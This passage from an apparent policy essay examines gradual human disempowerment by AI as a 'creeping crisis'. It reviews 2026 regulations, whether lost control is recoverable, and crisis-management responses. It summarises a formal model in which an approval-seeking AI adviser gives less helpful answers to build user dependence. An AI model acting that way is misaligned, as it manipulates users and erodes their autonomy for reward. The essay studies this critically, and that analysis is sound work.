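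The code of practice that accompanies these rules lists four dangers that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In the code, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a particular model. This differs from gradual disempowerment, because a country could hand its whole administration to perfectly obedient models without losing control in this sense. Only the part on manipulation, which covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, has much to do with people's influence over society.

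California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most advanced ones, is less directly about gradual loss of control. According to the California governor's office (2025), it sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and creates civil penalties that the state's attorney general can enforce. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Gradual disempowerment falls outside this definition because it doesn't happen in a single incident. Illinois and New York have adopted similar laws, which also rely on transparency and audits. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

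The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* reports that the accord makes companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia responsible for the safety of their own AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These could help a company catch a dangerous model, but the accord does not address how much of their work the company's customers hand over to AI.

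The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments plan to compare how they test advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC.

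That understanding comes closer to protecting human influence than most of the laws do, because it preserves a role for soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state's need for soldiers helps keep it answerable to its people. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the two governments left the understanding out of their written statements. It also quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who fears that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A general who approved every recommendation within seconds would still be taking part in the decision, but might have little influence over it.

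### Rules about culture

Few measures concern AI's place in culture. In the EU, companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and mark AI-generated material in a form that software can detect. The marking duty has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026, when an EU ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent also took effect (William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026)). Marking could help researchers measure how much of what people read and hear comes from machines, but it does not change that amount.

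China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, are the only ones covered here that directly address people's attachment to AI companions. China's internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine and to step in when users became dependent. It would also have barred providers from designing a service to replace human contact. No government has come closer to regulating the cultural mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the draft would also have barred content that the authorities consider a threat to national security, so it would have protected people's ties with one another while giving the state more control over what they and their chatbots can say.

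### Three meanings of "partial"

Regulation can be partial in three ways. It can be divided, with rules that apply in some places but not others. It can be weak because it is voluntary or delayed, carries small penalties, or lacks enforcement staff. It can also be aimed at a threat other than gradual loss of control. The table shows which of these apply to each measure as of early December 2026.

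| Measure | Does it bind? | System it affects | Does it protect human influence? | Why it is partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: oversight of high-risk AI | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Economy, state | Yes, in individual decisions | Weak: delayed, with older systems exempt |
| EU: general-purpose models | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Culture, through manipulation | Only slightly | Aimed mostly at other threats |
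| EU: marking AI material | Yes | Culture | Only slightly | Aimed at deception |
| California: AI and dismissals | Yes, from July 2027 | Economy | Yes, in discipline and dismissal | Divided; weak penalty |
| California: notices of automation layoffs | Yes, from January 2027 | Economy | No, but provides evidence | Divided |
| California, Illinois, New York: frontier models | Yes, though New York's has not started | None directly | No | Divided; aimed at sudden disasters |
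| China: human-like AI services | Yes, since July 2026 | Culture | Yes, in personal relationships | Divided; also serves state control |
| White House accord | No | None directly | No | Weak; aimed at unsafe models |
| UK: existing regulators and data law | Data law binds | Economy, state | Yes, through review on request | Weak: relies on complaints |
| US–China understanding on military AI | No | State | Yes, in the use of force | Weak: unwritten |

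The most visible problem is that regulation is divided, especially in the United States. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws. A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules for the largest models. Its original text would have stopped states from adding certain duties, but one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand. Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation but is unsure of its scope and timing, because Trump can still veto it.

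But a single rulebook would not necessarily protect people better. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard", which could have overridden stronger state laws. Differences between jurisdictions' rules matter for gradual disempowerment mainly when a strict rule puts a firm or country at a disadvantage. Hardly any company would leave California to avoid checking its dismissals, but if a rule limited how many jobs a firm could automate, competitors elsewhere could undercut that firm. The problem is harder between the US and China, because Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside inspection of its models and the US has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty.

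Weak regulation is easier to fix, at least in principle, because the EU can hire more staff and its postponed duties will eventually apply. The unit that evaluates models for the Commission had 36 people just before its powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk summarises an open letter criticising the most demanding duties for relying on what companies declare about their own models, and calling for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

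More staff and wider agreement would not help when a law is aimed at a different threat. If every country adopted California's frontier law and enforced it perfectly, there would be fewer dangerous incidents, but people could still lose influence at the same rate. Wilkinson and colleagues say that most existing efforts are limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Even the few laws that protect human influence do so one decision at a time, for example by keeping a person in charge of a dismissal or a loan. No law in the table concerns whether the economy still needs workers or the state still needs taxpayers.

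The debate in November shows how easily a warning about gradual loss of control can lead to a proposal aimed at a different problem. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "'handover' of society to AI". According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Such a ban might prevent the most extreme handover, but ministries and firms could keep delegating to the models they already have.

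### How much regulation is enough?

People who doubt the threat have a good case that existing rules are adequate or even excessive. No statistic shows that people have lost influence to AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.5 per cent over ten years. Older laws also still apply. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether or not a computer recommended it, and public inquiries eventually condemned both the Dutch and the Australian benefit schemes without any special law on AI.

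New rules also have drawbacks. When Newsom vetoed the broader employment bill in 2025, he objected that it would require notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", HR Dive reported. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association behind the count of state laws, argues that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This should also concern people who fear gradual disempowerment, because if only the largest companies can afford to comply, regulation could concentrate influence over AI in fewer hands.

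The association's estimate that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive, since it depends on the association's own assumptions about how quickly firms would adopt AI. But the sceptics can argue without it that governments have regulated the harms they can identify, such as deepfakes, unfair dismissals and break-ins, and have sensibly left alone a harm that nobody has measured.

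This argument exposes a weakness in the rule. No authority is responsible for preventing a UFO invasion either, yet nobody calls the response to UFOs insufficient. The lack of a responsible authority matters only if the threat is real, and the rule can't be used to tell whether it is.

One way around the disagreement is to judge laws by their own aims, since even a sceptic can accept that a law should do what lawmakers intended. The EU wanted people to oversee high-risk AI from August 2026 but missed that date because its own preparations were late. It could still achieve that aim, and most of California's new employment rules have not taken effect, so it is too early to judge either by this standard.

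Aqrawi-Whitcomb (2026), in *Managing the AI Future*, would judge any requirement by whether it helps an institution understand, challenge, pause or "safely degrade" a system, which means keeping a service going in a reduced form when the technology fails. She writes about public bodies that work under war, power cuts or shortages of money, such as the regional government of Iraqi Kurdistan, whose digital payroll serves more than 800,000 people. A sceptic about gradual disempowerment could accept this standard too, because any sensible organisation wants to be able to pay its staff when its software breaks down.

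Once they apply, the EU's duties for high-risk AI would protect people's ability to understand, challenge and pause AI fairly well. California's rule on dismissals would also help people challenge it. But these measures do little to protect the ability to keep working without AI. The closest requirement is in a separate EU law on digital resilience, which since January 2025 has required banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave an important technology supplier. A bank could comply by planning to switch to another company's AI, without employing anyone who could do the work without it.

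Ownership, meaning an authority's accepted responsibility for the threat, gives the clearest result. European regulators are responsible for particular systems and models, and California's Labor Commissioner for particular dismissals. The US Federal Reserve has a legal duty to promote maximum employment, but it works mainly through interest rates and cannot decide whether a firm hires a person or buys software. No authority is responsible for the combined effect of these delegations on people's influence. The criterion is therefore met if human influence really is eroding, but the evidence does not settle whether it is. The lack of a responsible authority is not separate evidence of a crisis.

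### Depending on the cause

Authorities may also do too little because people depend on whatever produces the threat. Boin and colleagues write that a society may "decide" to live with a creeping crisis if removing its cause would require too much sacrifice in the short term. The quotation marks are theirs, and they fit because usually nobody makes such a decision. Each authority deals with its own immediate problem, and none addresses the cause.

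Living with a threat can also be reasonable. Societies accept thousands of road deaths a year because people value driving, and they use seat belts and speed limits to reduce the number. But drivers know roughly what risk they are accepting, whereas nobody can yet say how much influence people are giving up in return for AI.

The history of AI regulation fits the idea of dependence fairly well. Britain put off regulating AI while it sought American investment, and Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the EU's retreat partly to fear of stifling growth. The Digital Omnibus postponed the oversight duties, which would affect banks, employers, schools and police forces across Europe. At the same time, it added the ban on AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated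 nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports. Hardly any legitimate business depends on such systems. California similarly rejected the broad employment bill and then accepted the narrow one.

But this pattern has other explanations. Cheap rules pass more easily than expensive ones in every field, and the EU's stated reasons for the delay were practical. Boin and colleagues also cite the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's phrase "no solution, no problem", meaning a problem without a remedy rarely gets political attention. There is no obvious remedy for an economy that needs fewer people, so politicians might neglect the subject even if nobody depended on AI.

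AI also differs from antibiotics in that patients already rely on antibiotics, while much of what governments and investors are relying on from AI is benefits they still expect. Wilkinson and colleagues described AI in March 2026 as a small part of the world economy, so governments are holding back on regulation partly for the sake of growth that has not arrived. If it arrives, more employers and public services will depend on AI, and a rule that would be inconvenient in 2026 could become very expensive. Aqrawi-Whitcomb warns that a government has the most power to demand safeguards before it signs a contract, and loses that power once salaries or electricity supplies depend on the system.

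## Whether lost control could be won back

Recoverability means whether people could regain lost influence once they recognised the loss and tried to reverse it. A government that depends on an AI system has less power to change it, and a society that depends on AI everywhere might find it hard to change anything. If people could still regain their influence, a slow response to gradual disempowerment would be harmful but tolerable. Otherwise, governments would have to act before they had clear evidence, when they are least likely to act.

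### What crisis researchers assume about recovery

None of the five features of a creeping crisis concerns recovery. A threat can qualify whether its damage is temporary or permanent, so a government cannot tell from the label alone how long it can safely wait. But Boin and colleagues make assumptions about recovery when they describe how creeping crises unfold. They think the slow build-up gives authorities time to act. They expect that attention may eventually converge, when citizens, journalists and politicians all see how much damage the threat could do and demand an immediate remedy. They also state their assumption that a society with a shared sense of crisis will try to end it. On this account, a society may fail to act for years but still gets a chance to respond once the threat is obvious.

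Somebody also has to be able to respond. Boin and colleagues compare public institutions with T cells, the immune cells that find and destroy invaders. Institutions likewise notice a problem, judge whether it is dangerous, and deal with it. The comparison makes waiting look fairly safe, because a body that defeats a small infection comes out stronger and may even become immune without treatment. But Boin and colleagues add that T cells sometimes fail to switch on, and that they need sleep and food, much as institutions need political support.

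The researchers don't claim that recovery is certain, and they write that a creeping crisis can build up until it is too late. They describe a tipping point in the threat as the last moment to intervene, and they draw on complexity theory to suggest that a system may be working at its best just before it collapses. Even after a crisis has broken out, it may go on creeping while politicians tire of it. Institutions that had years of warning also lose public trust, which the researchers call a "slow drip". A distrusted government then finds it harder to organise a response, and a poor response reduces trust further.

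This loss of trust is the closest the article comes to gradual disempowerment. But distrusted institutions still need their citizens' cooperation, and a new government can win trust back. In gradual disempowerment, institutions might be popular and well run, yet have less and less need to do what people ask.

AIDS, which Boin and colleagues treat as a creeping crisis, fits better. HIV destroys T cells, so infections that a healthy body could handle become deadly. Gradual disempowerment would also damage a society's defences. But people with HIV can regain much of their immune system if they take the right drugs, though usually less of it if they start late. The drugs help because they come from outside the immune system. A country that had lost control of its own institutions might get similar help from other countries, but if the loss were worldwide, nobody would be left to give it.

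### Why the loss might be permanent

People have regained control of bad institutions many times, by voting out governments, breaking up monopolies and overthrowing dictators. Kulveit and colleagues accept that economies, cultures and states have done terrible things and have changed radically within a few years. But they point out that all these systems relied on people, which left people with some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. Past recoveries are therefore weak evidence that people could regain control of institutions able to run without them.

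People's means of regaining control would also weaken. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because firms need the boycotters' money. Revolution, the last resort, often succeeds only because soldiers or police refuse to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to let a state watch people more closely, predict unrest and suppress it before it puts any pressure on the government, using automated forces that do not refuse orders. This would require surveillance and machines far more capable than any state is known to have.

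Using one system to repair another may only move the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution, for example, would give the state economic leverage over its citizens. They find the same difficulty in culture and politics. A state could protect people from manipulative AI content by deciding what can be published, but it would gain power over what citizens learn about the state itself. Giving voters more direct power would guard against this, but AI-made culture could then influence the state more by shaping what voters want.

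Losing control of one system can also cause people to lose control of another. For decades tobacco companies used their profits to influence legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that profit from replacing people with AI to do the same, and to have more money for lobbying each time they succeed.

The tobacco example also supports the view that lost control can be won back. More than 40 per cent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s, and little more than 10 per cent do now. Doctors, campaigners, courts and legislators achieved this against an industry that had far more money than they did. But it took decades, and throughout that time the reformers could vote, sue and publish research that other people read. It is uncertain whether people trying to regain control from AI would keep these powers for as long as they needed them.

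Kulveit and colleagues write that it is currently possible to intervene, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human control. They think limits on AI, such as rules that reserve decisions for people, would mostly delay the loss. The more profit a limit costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it. If only some countries kept strict limits, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence.

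Recovery may also become impossible long before most people are worse off. Kulveit and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2002 that a slow decline of this sort could take a long time to play out, but that early choices might decide whether it was inevitable.

### A threat that may never erupt

Crisis researchers expect a creeping crisis to produce outbursts, which give a society a chance to agree that something is wrong. Version A, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock destroys it, would end in a collapse that everybody noticed. Version B, in which institutions keep working but stop answering to people, might have no such moment. If the economy were growing and public services were improving, citizens, journalists and politicians would have no reason to become alarmed at the same time.

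People became alarmed in September 2026 after break-ins by AI agents and a researcher's public resignation. A ministry that slowly stopped needing its staff would produce neither kind of event. The first unmistakable sign of version B might be absolute disempowerment, when people could no longer afford food or energy and would have few means left to do anything about it.

An outside event, such as a war, a sudden rise in unemployment or the failure of a widely used AI system, could still turn the gradual loss of control into an acute crisis by showing people how much they had handed over. But people would have to connect the event to their loss of control. After a serious failure, the easiest response would be to repair or replace the system, and people would probably depend more on a better one.

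### What counts as permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the failure-mode analysis from October 2026, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on AI nor a long interruption of control is enough. To keep meaningful influence, people need a practical way to change an AI system's objectives, contest its decisions and revise the arrangements under which it works, but they don't have to supervise its every action or understand its every component.

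This definition makes permanence hard to prove, because a country that has not regained control by 2060 might still do so later. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to explain why each realistic route to recovery is closed. Formal rights do not prove that control can be recovered, because people could keep their legal authority while losing the ability to use it.

Examining particular ways of losing control is more practical than examining the whole future. If a tax office used AI to assess every tax return, one could ask whether parliament could still change the rules, whether a court could stop the system, and whether anybody could then process the returns. In May 2021 criminals disabled the computers of Ireland's health service, and hospitals kept treating patients, using pen and paper for records, because their staff knew the work. After twenty years of relying on AI for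 diagnosis and scheduling, a hospital might no longer have such staff.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure or sources of information. If a parliament, a court and an auditor all used the same company's AI to summarise evidence, a fault in that AI could mislead all three. Someone who counted them as three separate safeguards would then overestimate how easily control could be won back.

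The paper also splits the probability of a permanent loss into two parts that add up to the total. The first is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it leads to a permanent loss. The second is the probability of a permanent loss without any catastrophe, which includes gradual disempowerment. An assessment that covers only catastrophes implicitly sets the second part to zero. The paper does not estimate any of these probabilities, so the formula can be used to check whether an assessment has left something out, but not to estimate the size of the risk.

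### An invented example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows why it matters whether people's ability to recover control weakens along with their influence.

Suppose that people's influence over their institutions, *h*, starts at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and falls by 0.04 a year as they hand over more roles to AI. If nobody responded, *h* would reach 0 after 25 years. Suppose also that a full effort to regain influence restores 0.06 a year at the start, while the losses continue.

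If people's capacity to restore their influence is fixed, they restore 0.06 a year however little influence they have left, for a net gain of 0.02 a year. They can start at any time and still recover completely, but each year of delay adds two years to the recovery.

People need influence to regain influence. They need votes that count, money, expertise and officials who listen. Suppose that influence, *h*, starts at 1 and falls by 0.04 a year, and that a full effort to regain it restores 0.06 × *h* a year. The yearly change is then 0.06*h* − 0.04, which is positive only if *h* is above 0.04 ÷ 0.06, or about 0.67. Below that level, influence keeps falling even with a full effort. A society that does nothing reaches that level after about 8.3 years.

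| Full effort begins after | Influence by then | Fixed capacity | Capacity that shrinks with influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.84 | Full recovery 8 years later | Full recovery about 11 years later |
| 8 years | 0.68 | Full recovery 16 years later | Full recovery about 54 years later |
| 9 years | 0.64 | Full recovery 18 years later | No influence left about 54 years later |
| 12 years | 0.52 | Full recovery 24 years later | No influence left about 25 years later |

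If capacity shrinks, a society that begins trying to regain control after eight years eventually regains all its influence, while one that begins a year later eventually loses all of it. The two would be hard to tell apart for a long time. Ten years into their efforts, influence would be about 0.69 in the first and 0.62 in the second, a difference that no existing indicator of human influence could detect.

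The result is also sensitive to the speed of the loss. If influence falls by 0.05 a year instead of 0.04, the limit rises to about 0.83, and a society that does nothing reaches it after about 3.3 years. A loss that is a quarter faster therefore cuts the time to act by 60 per cent. A government that underestimates how fast AI will advance may have much less time than it thinks.

The example cannot show which assumption is true. In 2026 people can still reverse harmful delegation in at least some cases. The Dutch and Australian governments abandoned automated benefit schemes that harmed many families, after courts, journalists and politicians exposed them. These reversals fit both assumptions. Even if people's capacity to regain control shrinks with their influence, it would still be almost intact while their influence was high.

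### What a mathematical model of advice proves

The closest thing to a proof covers a much smaller case, with one person and one AI adviser. Some AI safety researchers have proposed making AI safe by letting it only answer questions, since people are free to ignore the answers. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, examines whether this protection lasts over a long relationship.

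In each round of the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Engaging or flattering messages increase this reliance, and it fades if they stop. If a message builds reliance at rate η and reliance fades at rate δ, reliance in the next round is (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε). Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can no longer work out the route alone, even though the driver's goals have not changed.

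Oberman measures a person's power by the result they could still guarantee if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. He proves that relying more on the adviser never raises this guarantee and may lower it. The proof assumes, reasonably for a chatbot, that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone.

He then asks when an adviser that seeks the user's approval would try to build reliance. It can always give the most helpful answer, or it can give a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. The less helpful answer earns less approval now but more later, because the model assumes that users who already rely on an adviser rate it more highly. In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round and, starting from no reliance, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. Whether the later gains outweigh the initial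 loss depends on γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with one now.

Building reliance is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.91. If γ is 0.95 and reliance does not fade, the model's formulas imply that the best strategy is to build reliance up to about 47 per cent and then give only helpful answers. At 0.99, the figure is about 90 per cent. Oberman connects γ with how long a company lets an assistant remember its users. The same assistant could therefore be harmless in short sessions but encourage dependence in long ones.

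A regulator might check once, before release, that no single message can change a person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message would pass, and reliance would still grow. Oberman proves that no check of this kind can guarantee that the loss stays below the maximum if it ignores how long the relationship lasts. A limit on reliance that the adviser cannot influence works better, because it limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. Regularly wiping the adviser's memory and resetting the person's reliance can remove the adviser's incentive to build reliance. In the example with γ at 0.95, the adviser's best strategy includes building reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but not in sessions of 15. Neither safeguard restores what people have already lost by following bad advice.

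Someone may stop relying on an adviser and still have to live with the decisions they made earlier. Oberman proves that a limit on reliance cannot undo past harm, but his proof uses an example with a bad situation that nobody can leave. It therefore shows that lasting harm is possible under his assumptions, not that it is common.

The model also assumes that a person either obeys the AI's advice or ignores it, and never uses it to form a better plan of their own. It keeps the person's goals fixed, although a persuasive adviser might change them. It omits the loss of skills, which would make recovery harder, since a driver who stopped using the assistant would still have forgotten how to navigate. Oberman works out which behavior would benefit an adviser that seeks approval, but does not report observing it in any company's assistant. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average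 ratings to conversations that might disempower them, which is consistent with his assumption about approval but does not establish it.

The biggest gap is between one person and a society, because Oberman says that his guarantees apply to single relationships. A limit on reliance works only if the adviser cannot influence the people who enforce it, and the officials enforcing a national limit would be using AI too. The invented example has the same problem when capacity shrinks with influence. The model makes it more plausible that capacity shrinks this way, but does not prove it for governments.

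### Resistance, conflict and reversal

The invented example lets people do nothing for years. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, objects to a similar assumption in the best-known gradual scenarios, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. Society therefore slides towards disaster without much opposition, which Jedlička says would be historically unusual.

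English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks resistance to AI could be stronger than earlier resistance to machines because many of the people it threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Psychologists have also found that people who feel they are losing their freedom to someone else often try to restore it. If the public blames AI for a wave of redundancies, people may resist it even if AI was not the cause.

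Resistance could begin before the technology is capable enough to justify it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect extremely advanced AI to arrive soon. A warning about losing control might then not come true because people acted on it and prevented the loss. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, the United States and China regulate AI and protect workers in very different ways. If some societies kept more control than others, they might show the rest how to recover it.

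The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution, but mainly to explain why AI would make them ineffective. People also resisted in 2026, when voters rejected data centres, unions supported limits on automated dismissals, and politicians called for bans. Most of this opposition concerned other dangers, but some of it could still slow the handover of work and decisions to AI.

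The historical cases are better evidence that people resist than that they win. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. British soldiers and courts suppressed the Luddites, and the factories kept their machines. Workers later gained a great deal of influence through trade unions and the vote, but the factories still needed them then, just as the studios still needed the screenwriters when they won. None of these cases shows that people can win back influence from institutions that no longer need them.

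Jedlička describes another process that makes recovery harder. Early choices can become too expensive to reverse, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute between rival railway gauges in 1846. He uses such cases to show that human decisions shape technology, but they also show that later generations may find those decisions hard to undo.

In the invented example, people may start to respond long before 8.3 years have passed, in which case they never reach the limit. Resistance may also grow as influence falls. Suppose that losing influence provokes opposition, which restores 0.02 a year when people have no influence left and proportionally less when they have some. The limit then falls from 0.67 to 0.5. The opposition also slows the decline, so a society that makes no deliberate effort reaches the new limit only after about 14.4 years. If the opposition could restore up to 0.04 a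 year, people could recover from any level above zero.

Conflict can also make things worse. Jedlička notes that a government that suppresses a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades, or permanently. If people revolted after five years, when their influence stood at 0.80, and the crackdown reduced it by 0.15, it would fall to 0.65. That would put it below the original limit of 0.67 more than three years sooner than if they had not revolted.

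His argument is therefore good reason to distrust the smooth decline in the example, and any date calculated from it. But it does not show that recovery is always possible. Recovery would depend on how much people could still achieve when their institutions no longer needed them. Jedlička himself warns against survivorship bias, which means judging a danger only by the cases people survived. Societies have corrected many harmful uses of technology, but none has faced AI that was more capable than people. He also accepts that people could lose control permanently even if they lived peacefully alongside such AI.

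Jedlička also suggests that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time, until a revolt or revolution seemed to come from nowhere. Version B might then erupt after all, because of people's reactions rather than an AI failure. This would give society the shared sense of crisis that Boin and colleagues describe. But revolutions tend to surprise even their participants, so nobody could count on one happening while recovery was still possible.

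### Lasting damage in other creeping crises

Lasting damage alone does not set AI apart from other creeping crises. Boin and colleagues list climate change as a creeping crisis, and much of its damage will last for centuries. If people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, the world would probably stop warming within a few years or decades, but it would not cool quickly. Seas would keep rising as the oceans absorbed heat and the ice melted, and extinct species would not return. The Dutch government permanently closed the Groningen gas field in 2024, but the tremors there have continued.

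A government in 2100 will not be able to restore a coastline flooded by rising seas, but if it still answers to its citizens, they can vote for sea walls, help for people who have to move, or cleaner energy. Gradual disempowerment would weaken people's ability to make such decisions, and so their ability to deal with climate change, disease or any other threat.

This contrast is only partial. Oil companies have used their profits to oppose climate laws, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect AI firms to oppose limits on automation. Droughts and floods can also weaken the governments that must deal with them. Boin and colleagues mention a creeping crisis that attacks institutions directly, in which experts had warned that money from Dutch organised crime was undermining the integrity of public bodies. But a criminal gang corrupts particular officials, and other officials can investigate them.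 Competition would push courts, ministries, firms and armies towards AI at the same time and in many countries, leaving fewer unaffected institutions to correct the others.

Climate change is also much easier to measure. Jedlička points out that societies recognised the long-term harm of fossil fuels only after they had come to depend on them, which could happen with AI too. But scientists can now estimate how much warming would cause particular kinds of lasting damage. Most estimates of the warming that would eventually melt the Greenland ice sheet lie between about one and three degrees above pre-industrial temperatures. The range is wide, but governments can use it to decide how much warming to risk. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how far human influence could fall before people could no longer recover it, and Kulveit and colleagues list this among the questions that research has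 yet to answer.

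## Which responses the label recommends and which of them fit

A government responding to gradual disempowerment has to choose measures without knowing what level of human influence is safe. Crisis researchers introduced the label "creeping crisis" for this kind of situation. Magnus Ekengren, one of the three who defined it, complained in Swedish Defence University's *Imagining the consequences of creeping crises* (2021) that earlier concepts had "not helped us to take early action". The advice that comes with the label is therefore mostly about acting sooner. Some of it suits the gradual loss of human control to AI, but some could make the loss worse.

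### What crisis researchers advise

Boin and colleagues compare institutions to T cells, which implies that officials have to detect an anomaly, judge how dangerous it is, and neutralise it without side effects. Avoiding side effects is often the hardest part. A chapter in their book describes governments that refused to let citizens who had joined foreign wars come home. This kept a possible danger out of the country but left the fighters in refugee camps where more people could become radicalised.

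Before neutralising a threat, a government has to decide how seriously to treat it. It can ignore the threat, which takes no money or effort and turns out well if the threat goes away. It can monitor it, gathering evidence without restricting anybody. It can contain it, for example by limiting how far public bodies may rely on AI. Or it can declare a crisis, which justifies exceptional powers and involves asking the public for sacrifices.

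The last chapter of the 2021 book gives leaders eight recommendations:

1. Accept that creeping crises are real, and plan for them.
2. Build a team to search for signals, with risk analysts, intelligence experts, complexity specialists and people who have political contacts.
3. Learn to hold the public's attention, which faded quickly after the first wave of Covid-19.
4. Obtain legal powers for quick and massive intervention, under democratic control.
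5. Treat each intervention as an experiment. Start from the assumption that it has no effect, watch for unintended results and adjust it.
6. Do not consider a problem closed after a well-handled incident until somebody has shown that the underlying cause is gone.
7. Find out whether the threat grows out of something that society depends on.
8. Be open about the threat and the measures, although voters seldom reward a government for preventing something.

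Boin and colleagues admit that the list may seem to offer many general principles and few specifics. It also presupposes the diagnosis, so the advice to "embrace the creeping crisis" is little help to a government that does not yet know whether it faces such a crisis.

A bigger difficulty is that the advice comes from cases where ignorance was not the main obstacle. For threats such as antibiotic resistance and climate change, Boin and colleagues easily found networks of experts who understood the problem, and they concluded that the real challenge was getting politicians and the public to pay attention. In 2026, by contrast, politicians and journalists paid plenty of attention to AI, but nobody had measured whether people were losing influence to it. A campaign for more attention would probably have produced more concern about rogue agents rather than about gradual loss of influence. The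 researchers also want indicators of how a threat builds up and escalates, because "what can't be measured is easily disputed", and for AI those indicators should come first.

### A threat without an owner

Detecting and judging a threat is somebody's job only if an authority has accepted responsibility for it. Boin and Lodge (2019) explain in *The Twilight Zone between crisis and risk management* why authorities tend not to take responsibility for creeping crises. Modern governments employ risk managers, who estimate the likelihood and damage of dangers they can define and try to prevent them through inspections and routine procedures. Governments also employ crisis managers, who take over once something has gone wrong and work under great urgency and uncertainty. A creeping crisis is very uncertain but not urgent. Risk managers neglect it because they cannot calculate its consequences,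 and crisis managers reject it because it has not yet become a crisis.

AI policy has the same gap. Regulators applying the EU's AI Act are mostly risk managers, since they ask whether a particular system is dangerous and how its maker controls the danger. The security staff and investigators who handled the attack on Hugging Face were crisis managers. If a ministry slowly stops needing its officials, neither group has anything to do, because the ministry's software may comply with every rule and there is no intrusion to stop.

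Boin and Lodge call for a new type of organisation, with its own resources, to watch threats of this kind. Its hardest decision would be when to "promote" a threat to the crisis managers. They expect it to be constantly tempted to hand the threat back to the risk managers, and sometimes to go straight into emergency mode. They suggest learning from the joint centres that help intelligence agencies get around bureaucratic borders, and from organisations that keep spare capacity for stranded patients, students or holidaymakers. They consider the obstacles almost insurmountable in the European Union, because member states disagree about what European cooperation is for.

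Such an organisation could take responsibility for finding out whether human influence is falling overall, which no authority does now. It could hardly be responsible for the remedy as well, since ministries decide how many officials, teachers or soldiers they employ. A workable division would make each ministry answerable for its own ability to operate without AI, and the monitoring body for checking the results and adding them up. Ministers may resist even this. Boin and colleagues observe that acting on a crisis establishes ownership of it, which a cautious government may prefer to avoid. Ministers can also easily ignore a body that can only publish reports, unless parliament obliges them to respond.

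### Four kinds of intervention

Kulveit and colleagues approach the problem from AI safety and propose four kinds of intervention.

- **Measuring human influence.** As well as indicators for the economy, culture and the state, they want early warnings of feedback between them. Researchers could track how much AI contributes to lobbying and financial regulation, for example, because these turn economic power into political power and back.
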